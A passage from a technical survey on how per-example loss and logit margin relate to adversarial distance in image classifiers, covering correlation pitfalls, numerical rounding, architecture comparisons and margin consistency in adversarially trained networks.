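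The raw scale is less sensitive to what happens among low-loss examples, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy here. One of these examples has a loss of 0.0025, which should correspond to a distance of 6, but its actual distance is far from that.

Lowering the outlier's loss to 0.0000001 barely moves the raw correlation, to −0.48, but makes the log correlation *positive*, at 0.37. The rank correlations don't change, since the example already had the lowest loss. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* shows the same pattern by adding points to 100 observations of two uncorrelated variables. Pearson's correlation grew as a single added point moved away from the rest, but Spearman's was insensitive to how far it moved. With many outliers, both correlations were inflated.

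Using only six examples exaggerates these effects. With 100 examples spread evenly between distances 1 and 5, the original outlier moves the log correlation only to −0.89, Spearman's to −0.94 and Kendall's to −0.96. A real study has hundreds or thousands of examples, so one outlier can't distort the correlation much, but it can be distorted if a few percent of the examples are outliers.

A quick check is to leave out one item at a time and report the range of correlations. *CausalVerify* (2026) does this for a ranking of seven language models, and Kendall's correlation stays between 0.733 and 0.867. In the six-example set, Spearman's correlation is −1 if the outlier is removed and 0 if any one of the other five is removed instead, so the value of −0.14 for all six is unreliable.

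### Fits that resist outliers

Robust regression is meant to describe most of the data. To compare methods, we can use the margin implied by the loss as $x$, so that the first five examples lie exactly on a line with slope 1. The outlier has an implied margin of 5.99.

Least squares gives a slope of 0.22 for the six examples. Huber regression also squares small errors, but counts errors beyond a threshold $t$ only in proportion to their size. Its slope here is about $1 - 0.3t$, which is 0.70 with a threshold of 1 and 0.97 with a threshold of 0.1. The outlier still lowers the slope because Huber regression limits the effect of an unusual distance but not of an unusual margin, and the outlier has the largest margin. Theil–Sen regression takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, which is 1 here because ten of the fifteen slopes are 1. Theil–Sen can fail once more than about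 29% of the points are bad.

Some methods, called "skipped" correlations, also remove outliers before calculating the correlation. *Robust Correlation Analyses* compared them with Pearson's and Spearman's correlations on simulated bell-curve data with 10% outliers. Skipped correlations always recovered the true value, while Pearson's did so in 5% of cases and Spearman's in 49%.

Discarding outliers or giving them less weight makes sense if they come from errors such as failed attacks. But an example with a low loss that really is close to the boundary is a failure of the prediction, and anyone who relies on the loss needs to know about it. A Theil–Sen slope of 1 correctly describes five of the six examples but does not show that the prediction is wrong by a factor of twelve for the other. Robust slopes should therefore be reported with a measure of scatter.

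The slope also depends on which variable is $y$. Least squares assumes that the errors are in $y$. Distance should normally be $y$, because attacks measure it with error while the loss is almost exact. With the six examples, fitting margin as $y$ and then solving for distance gives a slope of 4.0 instead of 0.22, although the correlation is the same either way.

### Raw loss, log loss or implied margin

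Another weakness of the raw-loss correlation is that it depends on how confident the model is, even if the decision boundary doesn't move. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the five distances unchanged but changes the correlation as follows:

| Weight norm | Pearson, raw loss | Pearson, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.72 | −1.00 |

At a norm of 4, four of the five losses are almost zero, so the correlation mostly reflects the fifth. Comparing two architectures by raw-loss correlation could therefore favour whichever was trained for less time.

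The implied margin avoids the problem in a two-class linear model because it is proportional to distance there. It is also sensible for misclassified examples, since it becomes more negative as the model becomes more confident in the wrong class. Its correlation with distance has the opposite sign, +1 for the five examples and +0.23 for all six.

Privacy research uses the same transformation. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) tries to infer whether an example was in a model's training set by comparing the model's loss on that example with the losses of many other models. Across models, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, approximately followed a bell curve, but the loss and $p$ itself did not. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) writes this quantity as a function of the loss, $\log\big(e^{-\ell}/(1-e^{-\ell})\big)$,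 which is the implied margin. These results concern the spread across models, so they don't prove that the implied margins of different examples in one model follow a bell curve, but they suggest that a few extreme values are less likely to dominate after the transformation.

With many classes, one can also choose among the implied margin, the logit margin, and the logit gaps divided by the norms of the last layer's weight differences. Ngnawé and colleagues found, across 26 networks, that replacing the logit margin with the smallest of these scaled gaps changed $\tau$ by only 0.04 at most on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 at most on CIFAR-100.

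Researchers can also take the logarithm of the distance. The difference between 0.01 and 0.02 then counts as much as the difference between 1 and 2, which gives more weight to examples near the boundary. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* cautions that a transformation also changes what the coefficient describes. For example, a correlation with log loss is not evidence of a straight-line relation with loss.

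### Losses that round to zero

The log of the loss can't be used if the computer has stored the loss as zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains how this happens. Standard code adds $e^{-\tilde m}$ to 1 and takes the logarithm, where $\tilde m$ is the implied margin. Single-precision numbers just above 1 are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so once $\tilde m$ passes 16.6, the sum rounds to 1 and the computed loss is exactly 0. The limit is 36.7 in double precision but only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training.

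Precision deteriorates before the limit. In single precision, every implied margin between about 15.5 and 16.6 gives the same loss.

Trained networks can reach these margins. Barron and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition with a common optimiser setting, and its margins levelled off near 18, just past the single-precision limit.

In the five-example model with a weight norm of 4, the implied margins are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The last loss rounds to zero in single precision, and the last four round to zero in bfloat16. Dropping the zeros removes the examples farthest from the boundary. Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm keeps them, but their log losses then depend on the constant. The last example's true log loss is −20, but if its loss has rounded to zero, a constant of $10^{-8}$ puts it at −18.4 and one of $10^{-12}$ puts it at −27.6. Rank correlations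 avoid this arbitrary choice, but the zeros become ties.

Saving the logits and calculating $\tilde m$ directly from them solves this problem. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-\tilde m})$. A function for calculating logarithms of numbers close to 1, usually called `log1p`, can evaluate it accurately until $\tilde m$ reaches about 88. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, standard code returns a loss of zero, while the true loss is $3 \times 10^{-8}$ and the implied margin is 17.3. If only probabilities are available, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* recommends adding up the probabilities of the wrong classes instead of subtracting the correct class's probability from 1.

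### Distances capped at an attack budget

When an attack with a maximum budget fails, some studies may record the budget as the distance. With a budget of 2.5, the five distances become 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5.

| Summary | True distances | Capped distances |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, raw loss | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| Pearson, log loss | −1.00 | −0.84 |
| Spearman | −1 | −0.89 |
| Kendall, ties count as zero ($\tau_a$) | −1 | −0.70 |
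| Kendall, adjusted for ties ($\tau_b$) | −1 | −0.84 |

Capping the distances makes the raw loss look like the better predictor, because both the raw loss and the capped distances flatten out at large distances. A researcher who chose the scale with the highest correlation would therefore pick the wrong one.

Ties can also severely limit rank correlations. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Ngnawé and colleagues tested kept 67.7% accuracy under attack at 8/255. If they had capped their distances at 8/255, at least about two thirds of the images would have tied at the cap, making about 46% of all pairs ties. Even a perfect predictor would then have had a $\tau_a$ of at most 0.54 and a $\tau_b$ of at most 0.74. *CausalVerify* states that it uses $\tau_a$ and counts ties as neither agreement nor disagreement. Any study that caps distances needs to state which coefficient it uses and how it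 counts ties.

One alternative is to compare only the pairs whose order is known. In the capped example, seven of the ten pairs qualify, and all seven follow the expected order. Regression methods for censored data treat a capped value as "more than 2.5". Both approaches assume that every example the attack failed on needs a perturbation larger than the budget, which a failed attack can't prove.

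### Misclassified examples

Suppose we replace the sixth example, the low-loss outlier, with a confident error that lies 3.5 units on the wrong side of the boundary and has a loss of 3.53.

| Treatment of the error | Pearson, raw loss | Pearson, log loss | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1 | −1 |
| Record a distance of 0 | −0.71 | −0.98 | −1 | −1 |
| Record the distance to a changed prediction, 3.5 | 0.07 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −0.60 |

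Every row uses the same model and predictions. A study that leaves out misclassified examples should state how many it removed. A study that has to include them can use a signed distance, here −3.5, which restores the exact match with the implied margin.

### Averages within bins

A common way to plot thousands of examples is to sort them by loss, divide them into bins and plot each bin's average distance. The averages show the shape of the relation well, but they remove most of the scatter. If the bins are narrow and contain $n$ examples each, averaging divides the variance of independent scatter by $n$, so approximately

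$$R^2_{\text{bins}} = \frac{R^2}{R^2 + (1 - R^2)/n}$$

When training loss and adversarial robustness have a correlation of −0.50 across individual examples, grouping the examples into bins of 100 gives a correlation of −0.99 between the bin averages. Larger bins would bring the correlation even closer to −1 without improving predictions for any single example.

Error bars can understate how much individual examples vary. Ngnawé and colleagues plot their results by interval, with standard errors. A standard error describes uncertainty about the average, so with 500 images in an interval it is about 1/22 of the standard deviation of the individual distances. Their $\tau$ values don't have this problem because they come from individual images. In a plot, the 10th and 90th percentiles in each interval better show how well the loss predicts one example's distance.

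### Pooling classes, epochs or models

Pooling data from several epochs or models can weaken a relation or create one. Suppose the five examples keep the same distances over three epochs while the weight norm grows from 1 to 2 to 4. The correlation between implied margin and distance is exactly 1 within each epoch but only 0.62 across all fifteen pairs, because each distance is paired with three different margins. Pooling data from separately trained models has the same effect if their logits are on different scales.

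The opposite can happen with classes. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that combining two groups can produce a correlation that neither group has. Suppose loss and distance are unrelated within each of two equally common classes, but one class has lower losses and larger distances, each by two within-class standard deviations on a log scale. The pooled correlation is then −0.50. This correlation is real and would help find fragile examples in the combined data, but only by identifying the harder class. Calculating the correlation within each class, as well as the pooled one, separates the difference between classes from any relation within them.

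### A narrow range of losses

Correlation also depends on which examples a study includes. In the earlier case, with spreads of 0.8 in log margin and 0.3 in log slope, selecting examples whose log margins have half that spread reduces the correlation from 0.94 to 0.80, even though the spread in log slope is unchanged. Selecting only the examples with the lowest and highest losses inflates the correlation.

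Whether a range of losses is narrow depends on the scale. Late in training, every loss might be below 0.01 and seem to barely vary, but the implied margins could still run from 5 to 15. When two studies find different correlations, readers should therefore compare the ranges of implied margin before concluding that the networks behave differently. It is also useful to report the typical error in predicted distance alongside the correlation, because narrowing the range of losses doesn't necessarily increase that error.

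### What to report

For another group to compare its own correlation, a study needs to state:

- the model, the training method and checkpoint, and how many separately trained models the result covers;
- whether the examples come from the training set, how many there are, and how the researchers selected them;
- whether the losses come from the final model on unaltered images, or from training logs, where the weights keep changing and the images may be randomly cropped or flipped;
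- the scale of the loss and of the distance, the numerical precision, and the number of losses that rounded to zero;
- the norm, the attack and its settings, the budget if there was one, and the number of failures;
- the number of misclassified examples and the distance assigned to them;
- the exact coefficient, including the version of Kendall's $\tau$, and whether it comes from individual examples or bins, within or across classes;
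- the 5th and 95th percentiles of implied margin and distance, the fitted slope, and the typical prediction error;
- the uncertainty from resampling examples and, separately, from retraining the model.

For correctly classified examples, Kendall's $\tau_b$ and Pearson's correlation with the implied margin make a good default pair. The first measures how well the rankings agree, regardless of scale, and the second measures how close the relation between margin and distance is to a straight line. A scatter plot of individual examples shows most of the problems above. A file with each example's label, logits, measured distance and attack outcome is better still, because other groups can calculate any of these summaries from it.

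## Does the relation differ between linear, convolutional and residual models?

No published study appears to have plotted each example's training loss against its smallest adversarial perturbation across linear, convolutional and residual models. The comparison therefore has to draw on studies that used different measures. Most of them used the logit margin or confidence instead of the loss, and many of their results are for test images rather than training images.

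Experiments are least necessary for linear models, because the distance formula shows that loss ranks correctly classified examples by robustness perfectly with two classes and no pixel limits, and somewhat less accurately with ten classes. Only experiments can show how much less accurate the ranking is for convolutional and residual networks.

### A power law common to all the architectures

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, compared the widest range of architectures. They defined the adversarial error at size $\varepsilon$ as a model's accuracy on unperturbed images minus its accuracy under an attack of that size. For small $\varepsilon$, the error followed a power law:

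$$\text{adversarial error} \approx A\,\varepsilon^{B}$$

| Model | Images | Attack | Exponent $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected, simple convolutional | MNIST | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 32-layer residual | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| Inception, ResNet, NASNet and others | ImageNet | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Fully connected, trained on shuffled labels | MNIST (training set) | FGSM | 1.2 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 20-step PGD | 1.3 |
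| Fully connected | MNIST | One step towards the least likely class | 2.3 |

The exponent was close to 1 in the linear model, the residual networks, and even a network that had memorised random labels. In each model, doubling the perturbation therefore roughly doubled the number of images that changed class.

The constant $A$ varied more. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, an FGSM perturbation of 0.2 lowered the ImageNet models' accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. Because the exponents were so close to 1, this range implies that $A$ differed by a factor of roughly 2.5.

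The exponent varied more with the attack than with the architecture. Halving the perturbation cut the error by about 56% when the exponent was 1.2, but about 80% when it was 2.3. Architectures can therefore be compared only under the same attack.

Cubuk and colleagues explained the common exponent with the first-order estimate of distance to the boundary. Let $m(x)$ be the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, and let $\Gamma(x)$ be the rate at which a step along the loss gradient closes it. With two classes, $\Gamma(x)$ is the local slope. The estimated distance is $m(x)/\Gamma(x)$. Cubuk and colleagues replaced $\Gamma(x)$ with its average over the dataset, which makes distance proportional to the logit margin, as in a two-class linear model. The share of images within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary then equals the share with a margin below a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$.

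That share grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ if margins near zero are about as common as margins slightly above zero. To explain why margins would be distributed this way, they treated the logits as independent random draws, so that nothing keeps the top two apart. With ten logits drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for example, the top two are within 0.01 of each other about 10% of the time and within 0.02 nearly 20% of the time. The margins of the trained networks had a similar distribution near zero.

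### Why the power law doesn't reveal the ranking

The power law describes how many examples are near the decision boundary, but not which ones, so it can't show whether those examples have the highest losses.

For example, the residual unit from earlier has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 4 for negative ones. Its boundary is at zero, as is that of the linear model $g(x) = x$. If the examples are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the share within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is $\varepsilon$ in both models, so both have the same power law, with $A = 1$ and $B = 1$. But the Kendall correlation between loss and distance is −1 in the linear model and −0.625 in the residual unit.

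The same is true more generally. Suppose that slopes are independent of margins, with an average of $\bar s$, and that the density of margins near zero is $c$. An example with slope $s$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary if its margin is below $s\varepsilon$, which has a probability of about $cs\varepsilon$. Averaging over examples gives

$$P(d \leq \varepsilon) \approx c\,\bar s\,\varepsilon$$

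The exponent is 1 no matter how much the slopes vary, and the slopes affect $A$ only through their average. The exponents that Cubuk and colleagues found are therefore consistent with either an exact relation between loss and distance in all of their models or a loose one in the deep networks.

### Individual images on MNIST

Cubuk and colleagues also tested their theory on individual images, in the closest published match to a plot of loss against distance. For every MNIST test image, they measured the $\ell_2$ distance they had to move along the loss gradient before the prediction changed, and compared it with two estimates.

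An estimate based on each image's own margin and rate $\Gamma(x)$ was most accurate for images close to the boundary and more scattered for those farther away. This suggests that the relation is loosest among images the model classifies confidently, which have the lowest losses.

The other estimate was each image's logit margin divided by the same constant, so it ranked the images in the same order as the logit margin. Cubuk and colleagues describe it as strongly correlated with the measured distance but don't give a coefficient.

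The strong correlation may partly reflect how they measured distance. They searched only along a straight line set by the gradient at the original image, while a minimum-norm attack can change direction and find a shorter perturbation. Their plot therefore omits any scatter that these shorter perturbations would add.

They also found that in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with $\varepsilon$ below 50, the runner-up was the first class to overtake the original one. This is weaker support than it seems for using the logit margin, which compares the original class only with the runner-up. FGSM uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which weights the other classes by their probabilities and so tends to point towards the runner-up even if another class's boundary is closer.

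### Confidence and distance in convolutional and residual networks

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, ranked images both by distance and by confidence. They wanted to know how well each image represents its dataset, and they scored it in five ways:

- **Adversarial distance:** the size of the smallest perturbation that a Carlini–Wagner attack found, usually in $\ell_2$.
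- **Ensemble confidence:** the highest softmax probability, averaged over several models.
- **Ensemble agreement:** how similar the models' output probabilities are.
- **Holdout retraining:** how little a model's output on the image changes after further training on separate data.
- **Private training:** how much privacy protection, which adds noise to training, models can have and still classify the image reliably.

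The experiments used a network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network, and for ImageNet, eleven pretrained networks, including ResNet50, VGG16 and three DenseNets.

The five scores were strongly correlated overall on all four datasets, with ensemble confidence and ensemble agreement the most closely correlated pair. Adversarial distance correlated very strongly with holdout retraining on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it correlated most strongly with ensemble confidence and agreement.

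The residual network on CIFAR-10 resembled the small convolutional networks more than the ImageNet models, which suggests that the data, rather than residual connections, explain this difference. Carlini and colleagues suggest that confidence predicts distance better on ImageNet because the task is harder. On MNIST, most images received a probability of at least 0.999, even those with a wrong label.

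When the model's prediction matches the label, a probability of 0.999 corresponds to a loss of 0.001 and an implied margin of 6.9. Images with probabilities above 0.999 can still have very different margins. Averaging the probabilities hides most of these differences, because 0.999 and 0.999999 are almost equal.

Ensemble confidence can also rank images differently than a single model's loss does. Suppose ten models all give image A a probability of 0.99 for the correct class. Nine of them give image B a probability of 0.9999, and the tenth gives it 0.6. The ensemble's average confidence is 0.99 for A and 0.96 for B, so A ranks higher. But in nine of the ten models, B has the lower loss (0.0001 versus 0.01). Distance could therefore correlate more or less strongly with ensemble confidence than with one model's loss.

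Carlini and colleagues' scatter plot of the two rankings on the MNIST test set also shows a difference between classes. Images of the digit 1 had very high confidence but short adversarial distances.

They report that their scores gave broadly the same results when they changed the training settings or the architecture. If the rankings by distance and by confidence both stay about the same across architectures, the correlation between them should too. This is indirect evidence against a large effect of architecture, although "broadly the same" results could still be consistent with a moderate one.

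### Deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured logit margin and distance on the same images. They trained 25 copies of VGG16, a convolutional network without residual connections, on CIFAR-10 and averaged each test image's results over the copies. They estimated distance with the first-order formula instead of running an attack.

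They then compared the logit margin and the distance with the prediction depth. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, using the features at successive layers. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all these classifications match the network's final answer. Images with a smaller prediction depth tended to have larger logit margins (correlation −0.70) and larger distances (−0.69).

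It's tempting to conclude that margin and distance must therefore correlate strongly with each other, but these figures allow almost anything. If two quantities have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with a third, their own correlation must lie in the range

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

Here the correlation between margin and distance could lie anywhere from −0.03 to almost 1. It would be 0.48, the midpoint of that range, if the two had no linear association beyond what prediction depth explains. Even a directly measured correlation would need careful interpretation, because the first-order estimate of distance is calculated from the margin.

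Baldock and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers, then compared the same images' prediction depths, a measure of difficulty, across the three. ResNet18 agreed more closely with VGG16 than VGG16 did with the fully connected network. They suggest that this is because ResNet18 and VGG16 are both convolutional. Residual connections therefore seem to affect prediction depth less than convolution does.

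Raina and Gales (2023) report the least favourable result for confidence as a predictor of robustness, in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. They used FGSM to find the smallest successful perturbation for each CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image on VGG-19, a DenseNet and a ResNeXt (a type of residual network). They called an image attackable if that perturbation was below 0.05 and robust if it was above 0.39. They then trained small classifiers to recognise each kind of image from the networks' hidden features.

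Raina and Gales tested these detectors on new images and on a wide residual network that they had not used to train the detectors. The detectors identified attackable and robust images better than confidence did, and Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an "inadequate proxy" for distance to the boundary.

This result shows that hidden features contain information about distance that confidence lacks, as we would expect if slopes differ between images. It doesn't show that confidence is a poor predictor, because the detectors were trained on measured perturbation sizes, while confidence is a single number that wasn't fitted to the task. The test also sorted images into categories, so it gives no rank correlation to compare with other studies.

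Raina and Gales also report that the order of the images by perturbation size was nearly the same across different attacks. The choice of attack is therefore unlikely to have changed the ranking much on their networks, even if FGSM overestimated the distances.

More recent work on residual networks gives a reason why small and large perturbations might relate to the loss differently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) studies a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. It distinguishes perturbations that manipulate "non-robust features", which are fragile patterns that help predict the label, from "adversarial bugs", which change the prediction without using such patterns.

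In the ordinarily trained networks, the attack often needed smaller perturbations to exploit bugs than to exploit non-robust features. Above a certain perturbation size, it switched mainly to non-robust features. The smallest perturbation for an image and the perturbation that a fixed-budget attack returns may therefore exploit different weaknesses. A network's loss might predict one better than the other, but the experiments on perturbation size don't test this.

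### Separating architecture from accuracy and scale

A fair comparison would use models of similar accuracy and test every architecture with the same images, norm and attack. Each existing experiment fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

| Study | Linear | Convolutional | Residual | What prevents a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubuk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | The residual networks used different images from the linear model |
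| Carlini and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | The images changed along with the architecture |
| Baldock and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | The margin correlations are for VGG16 |
| Raina and Gales | No | Yes | Yes | Accuracy differed, and the test used categories |

Accuracy sometimes differed considerably between models. On CIFAR-100, Raina and Gales's VGG-19 classified 71.8% of test images correctly, compared with 82.5% for their ResNeXt.

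Such a gap can change the correlation between margin and distance even if the architectures are otherwise alike. Suppose two models each have two classes, and their margins (the correct class's lead, negative for errors) follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that slopes vary independently of margins, with a spread of 0.5 in their logarithm.

| Accuracy | Spread of log margins | Correlation of log margin and log distance |
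|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The table covers only correctly classified examples. The slopes vary equally in both models, but the more accurate one has a weaker correlation because fewer of its margins are close to zero, which narrows their spread. A residual network could therefore seem to have a weaker relation between loss and robustness than a linear model only because it makes fewer mistakes.

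Accuracy also affects the power law. If the average slopes are equal, the model with 99% accuracy has about a fifth as many examples near the boundary, so its $A$ is about a fifth as large.

Differences in logit scale could also create false differences between models. Baldock and colleagues trained one model on part of CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and another with a loss function and optimiser that don't encourage large margins. The average logit margin was 16 in the first model and 0.0002 in the second. With two classes, those margins would give cross-entropy losses of about 0.0000001 and 0.693. Computing rank correlations within each model, instead of comparing raw losses, would avoid this problem.

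Some evidence suggests that architecture affects robustness apart from its effect on ordinary accuracy. Cubuk and colleagues used an automated search to generate 9,360 networks for CIFAR-10 and trained each for 10 epochs on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. Accuracy under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 8$ correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy and only weakly with the number of parameters. But among networks with ordinary accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack varied by up to 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

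These networks had some adversarial training, and the results are for whole networks instead of individual images. The results suggest that architecture can move the decision boundary closer to the images or farther away, but they don't show whether it changes how well the loss ranks images by their distance from it.

A better way to compare architectures would be to divide each image's logit margin by its measured distance to the boundary, which gives the average rate at which the margin falls along the way. In a two-class linear model without pixel limits, this rate is the same for every image, so its logarithm has a spread of zero. In a deep network, the spread measures how far the relation departs from the linear case. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the spread, and the spread depends less directly on accuracy than a correlation does. If a residual and a convolutional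 network had similar spreads on the same images, any difference between their correlations would come mainly from their margins, or from how margins and rates vary together.

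## Does the relation hold in adversarially trained models, and can it replace an attack?

In most of the adversarially trained networks that researchers have measured, images with larger logit margins are usually farther from the decision boundary. The pattern is strong enough to use the margin to flag fragile predictions. But some networks don't follow it, and only an attack can show whether a particular network does, so the margin can't replace attacks entirely.

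### Why adversarial training may help

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for perturbations, up to a fixed size, that raise the loss on each batch of images as much as possible, and the training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the attack usually takes ten steps per image. A variant called TRADES instead minimizes the loss on the original images plus a penalty for differences between the network's output probabilities on the original and perturbed images.

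This may make the local slope more similar from one example to the next. Suppose a two-class network has a constant slope $s$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ around an example with margin $m$. The attack lowers the margin to $m - \varepsilon s$, so the loss on the perturbed example is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon s)}\right)$$

Two examples with the same margin of 3 but slopes of 2 and 6 both have an ordinary loss of 0.049, so ordinary training pushes equally on both. An attack with a budget of 0.4 lowers their margins to 2.2 and 0.6 and raises their losses to 0.105 and 0.437. The push on each example is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is now 0.10 and 0.35. Adversarial training therefore pushes about 3.5 times as strongly on the steeper example, and it can lower that example's loss by reducing the slope as well as by raising the margin.

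However, the slopes need not become equal. Adversarial training pushes on them less once the perturbed margin is large, and it doesn't act on slopes beyond the perturbation budget.

### The margin consistency theorem

Recall that in a margin-consistent network, every two inputs satisfy

$$d(x_1) \leq d(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \leq m(x_2)$$

Ngnawé and colleagues proved that this property is necessary and sufficient for a logit-margin cutoff to separate non-robust examples from robust ones perfectly at every budget. An example is non-robust at budget $\varepsilon$ if its adversarial distance is at most $\varepsilon$.

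The property is sufficient because the logit margin of the non-robust example with the largest distance can serve as the cutoff. In a margin-consistent network, every other non-robust example has a margin no larger than this, and every robust example has a larger one. For instance, if three examples have distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and margins of 1, 3 and 5, then at a budget of 0.03 a cutoff of 3 separates the first two, which are non-robust, from the third, which is robust.

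This condition is necessary. If the last two margins were swapped, the example at distance 0.02 would have a margin of 5 and the one at 0.04 would have a margin of 3. At a budget of 0.03, the cutoff would have to be at least 5 to flag the second example, but it would then also flag the third, which is robust. Any pair in the wrong order causes the same problem at some budget.

The theorem guarantees that a cutoff exists but doesn't give its value, so finding it still requires measuring some distances. The theorem also covers only perfect consistency, so experiments are needed to find out how well a cutoff works in a network with some pairs in the wrong order.

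### Measurements on robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, and they trained the rest themselves. For each network, they calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between the logit margins and FAB distances of the test images. They also tested smaller groups of networks for $\ell_2$ perturbations and for ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

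The table shows the correlations and how well the margin detects non-robust images. The detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of robust images that a margin cutoff wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the non-robust ones.

| Networks | Budget | Kendall's $\tau$ | Detection score | False alarms |
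|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% to 98% | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, DI0 | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, XU80 | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94% to 98% | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | 0.5 in $\ell_2$ | 0.66 to 0.80 | 96% to 99% | 6% to 22% |
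| ImageNet, 5 networks | 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91% to 96% | 25% to 36% |

The paper's text reports a highest correlation of 0.86, slightly above the highest value in its tables. Margin and distance rank 92.5% of pairs in the same order in the most consistent networks, but only 64% in DI0.

The pattern holds in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, as well as in convolutional and residual networks. The three vision transformers among the CIFAR networks have correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. In a strongly consistent CIFAR-10 network, the correlation also remained strong within each class, so differences between classes don't fully explain it.

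These correlations give a rough idea of how much slopes vary. If margins and slopes are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, a $\tau$ of 0.74 means that the spread of log slopes is about 0.43 times that of log margins. The ratio is about 0.24 for the best CIFAR-100 networks, 1.2 for XU80 and 2.1 for DI0. This estimate counts errors in the measured distances as variation in slope, so the true ratios may be lower.

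The experiments don't establish that adversarial training causes the strong correlation, because they include no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. Ngnawé and colleagues left these out because distances may not be meaningful when every image is vulnerable. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies margin consistency to microscope slides of lung tumours, also says that distance is hard to interpret in networks without adversarial training. That is reasonable at a budget of 8/255, where every image in such a network is non-robust and there are no robust images to separate out. But the images still have different distances, and a smaller budget would divide them into robust and non-robust, so the correlation could be measured.

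No independent study appears to have repeated the measurements across a similar range of robust networks.

### The two exceptions

Ding and colleagues trained DI0 with their MMA method, although one table in Ngnawé and colleagues' paper credits it to another team. MMA is designed to increase each example's distance to the boundary, and it gives each example its own perturbation budget. XU80 was trained with a 2023 method by Xu and colleagues that also increases these distances, using FAB during training to find the nearest point on the boundary.

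Both methods therefore act on each example's distance, while standard adversarial training uses the same budget for every example. One possible explanation is that the two methods lengthen the shortest distances without raising the logit margins to match, which would disturb the order. This can't be the full explanation, because Ding and colleagues' $\ell_2$ network has a correlation of 0.66, which is the lowest of the ten $\ell_2$ networks but far above DI0's 0.28.

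A network's accuracy under attack wouldn't have revealed the problem. XU80 has the third-highest accuracy under attack of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, at 63.9%, but the second-lowest correlation. The least robust CIFAR-100 network has only 19.0% accuracy under attack, yet its correlation is 0.83.

### Learning a better score from the features

Even in the two exceptions, the network's internal features contain information about distance that the logit margin does not. Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distances of 5,000 training images, keeping 1,000 for validation, and trained a small five-layer network to predict distance using the features of the layer before the logits. They call its output a pseudo-margin.

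| Network | Score | Kendall's $\tau$ | Detection score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

The pseudo-margin brings XU80 close to the weaker of the other networks but leaves DI0 well behind them. It takes little computation for each new image, but first requires attacks on thousands of training images. Its results also agree with Raina and Gales's finding that detectors trained on hidden features identify robust images better than confidence does.

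### What carries over to the training loss

These results concern logit margins on test images, so they don't directly give the correlation between training loss and distance.

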